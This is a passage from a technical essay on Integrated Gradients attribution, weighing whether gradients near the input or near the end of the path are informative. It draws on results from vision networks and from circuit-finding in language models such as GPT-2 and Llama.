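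A method can satisfy completeness and still give flat steps zero weight when each step has only one thing to credit. *IG-Lens* (2026) attributes a transformer's output probability to its layers, moving through them one at a time. It credits each step with the actual change in probability instead of a gradient, so flat steps get no credit and the credits sum exactly to the total change. This would not be enough for pixels, because they all change at once and the method would still have to divide each step's change among them.

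### The case for gradients near the input

Kamalov and colleagues have some reason to distrust the early gradients, because the start of the path lies outside the training data. In Inception-v3, on average, 90% of the rise is complete by the time the image reaches 28% of its full contrast against grey, so most of the rise probably happens on images fainter than those the network saw in training.

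Which part of the path is informative depends on what the user wants to know. The early gradients describe how the score rose from its value at the baseline, which is what IG is meant to explain. The late gradients show which small changes to a realistic photograph would raise or lower the score. On a plateau, the pixels with large gradients can differ from those that raised the score earlier. A large gradient there may accurately describe the network's behavior even though it contributed nothing to the rise. Removal tests cannot easily settle which gradients are preferable, because these tests also feed the network unnatural images.

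In language models, the problem of unfamiliar points is worse. The network's input is a list of embeddings, the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word), and a point halfway between a zero embedding and the embedding of "dog" doesn't correspond to any word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline for a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. The path starts from the embedding of the mask, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. The usual language models, which predict the next token, have no trained equivalent of the mask. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the whole path as states the model was trained on, but strictly this is true only of the two ends, because training replaces a token with the mask entirely and doesn't blend the two.

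A good baseline of this kind weakens the case for PS-IG because it leaves less reason to distrust the gradients at the start of the path.

Some results favour taking the gradient only at the input. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by how strongly a tiny change in its embedding would affect the prediction, using one backward pass and no path. Liu and colleagues tested the scores by removing tokens, on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and two datasets. Two of the method's three variants significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, one of these variants explains the model's whole distribution over next tokens and the other explains its confidence, whereas older methods explain the score of a single token. The gain may come from that difference rather than from taking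 the gradient at the input.

*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose the tokens that guide an intervention on a model's internal activations, reports the opposite preference. It found IG more reliable than plain gradients at the input or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, both in language models and in models that also take images. Plain gradients lack the displacement factor, so this comparison does not isolate path position either, but it does not support the idea that gradients at or around the input are enough.

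### A newer vision network

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) compares attribution methods on ResNet50 and on SwinT, a transformer for images, using tests that retrain the network. Retraining answers part of the objection to removal tests, because the network can adapt to the altered images. On SwinT, IG did about as well as the input multiplied by the gradient at the input. The paper takes this as a sign of a long plateau, because if most of the evenly spaced gradients come from the plateau, their average resembles the single gradient at its end.

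On this reading, uniform PS-IG would make the problem worse, because it moves IG closer to gradient times displacement. But equal scores do not prove that the maps are alike. According to the paper, the straight path also lets interactions between features cancel. A rising weight would not fix that either.

### Locating circuits in language models

Researchers also apply IG inside language models to find circuits, the small sets of components that account for most of a model's performance on a particular task. They run the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version that has a different correct answer, then use the activations from the corrupted prompt as the baseline and those from the original prompt as the input.

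Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, looked at the gradients along such a line for one connection in GPT-2, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. The gradients were close to zero in the first and last fifths and varied only in between. *EAP-GP* calls this saturation, but it differs from the plateaus in image classifiers, where the gradients are large and cancel. Gradients near zero waste steps but cannot dominate the sum, and a weight that increases along the line would have little to emphasize at the end. This is weak evidence about paths in general because it covers only one connection and five steps.

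Their larger experiment tests circuits by keeping the highest-scoring connections, replacing the activations on all others with corrupted ones, and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. The table shows the results when about 800 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections are kept.

| Gradients used | Name task | Seconds | Number task | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end of the line | 56.9% | 12.6 | 96.3% | 11.7 |
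| Five along the straight line | 62.4% | 49.7 | 97.6% | 44.3 |
| Five along a path that adapts to the model | 80.1% | 232.5 | 99.8% | 210.7 |

Averaging over the line works slightly better than using a single gradient, and changing the path helps more. Zhang and colleagues describe the single gradient as taken at the original activation, but their formula uses the corrupted one. Because it is unclear which end they used, the comparison is little help in deciding which half of the line to weight more.

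Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, seem at first to offer better evidence that the informative part of the path is the end near the input. They looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects, and compared ten-step IG with RelP, which needs only one backward pass, at the original prompt. RelP did better in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons chosen with it reproduced the model's behaviour nearly perfectly.

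RelP, however, replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same output on that prompt before it takes the gradient. One of these operations is SiLU, which turns a number a into a × σ(a), where σ is the sigmoid. RelP holds σ(a) fixed, so the slope becomes σ(a) and the slope times a is the whole output. IG from a baseline of zero gives the same number. For a = 2, both give 1.76, while the ordinary gradient times a gives 2.18. For this operation, RelP recovers the average slope over the whole path from a single point, so its success is not evidence that the raw gradients near the input can be trusted.

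### The missing experiment

The dementia study by Kamalov and colleagues comes closest to testing PS-IG on a trained network, but its exponential weight favours the later gradients much less than uniform sampling does. With a cut at 0.28, it favours them by a factor of 1.7 instead of 4.6.

A direct test would take little extra computation, because anyone repeating the experiment of Miglani and colleagues could compute PS-IG as a second weighted sum over the same 200 gradients. A third sum would test sampling the far end, which gives weights that fall along the path and so better suits an output that rises early. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output along the line before trusting an IG map. This plot is even more useful for PS-IG, because uniform sampling puts most of its weight on the plateau if the curve has levelled off by position 0.3.
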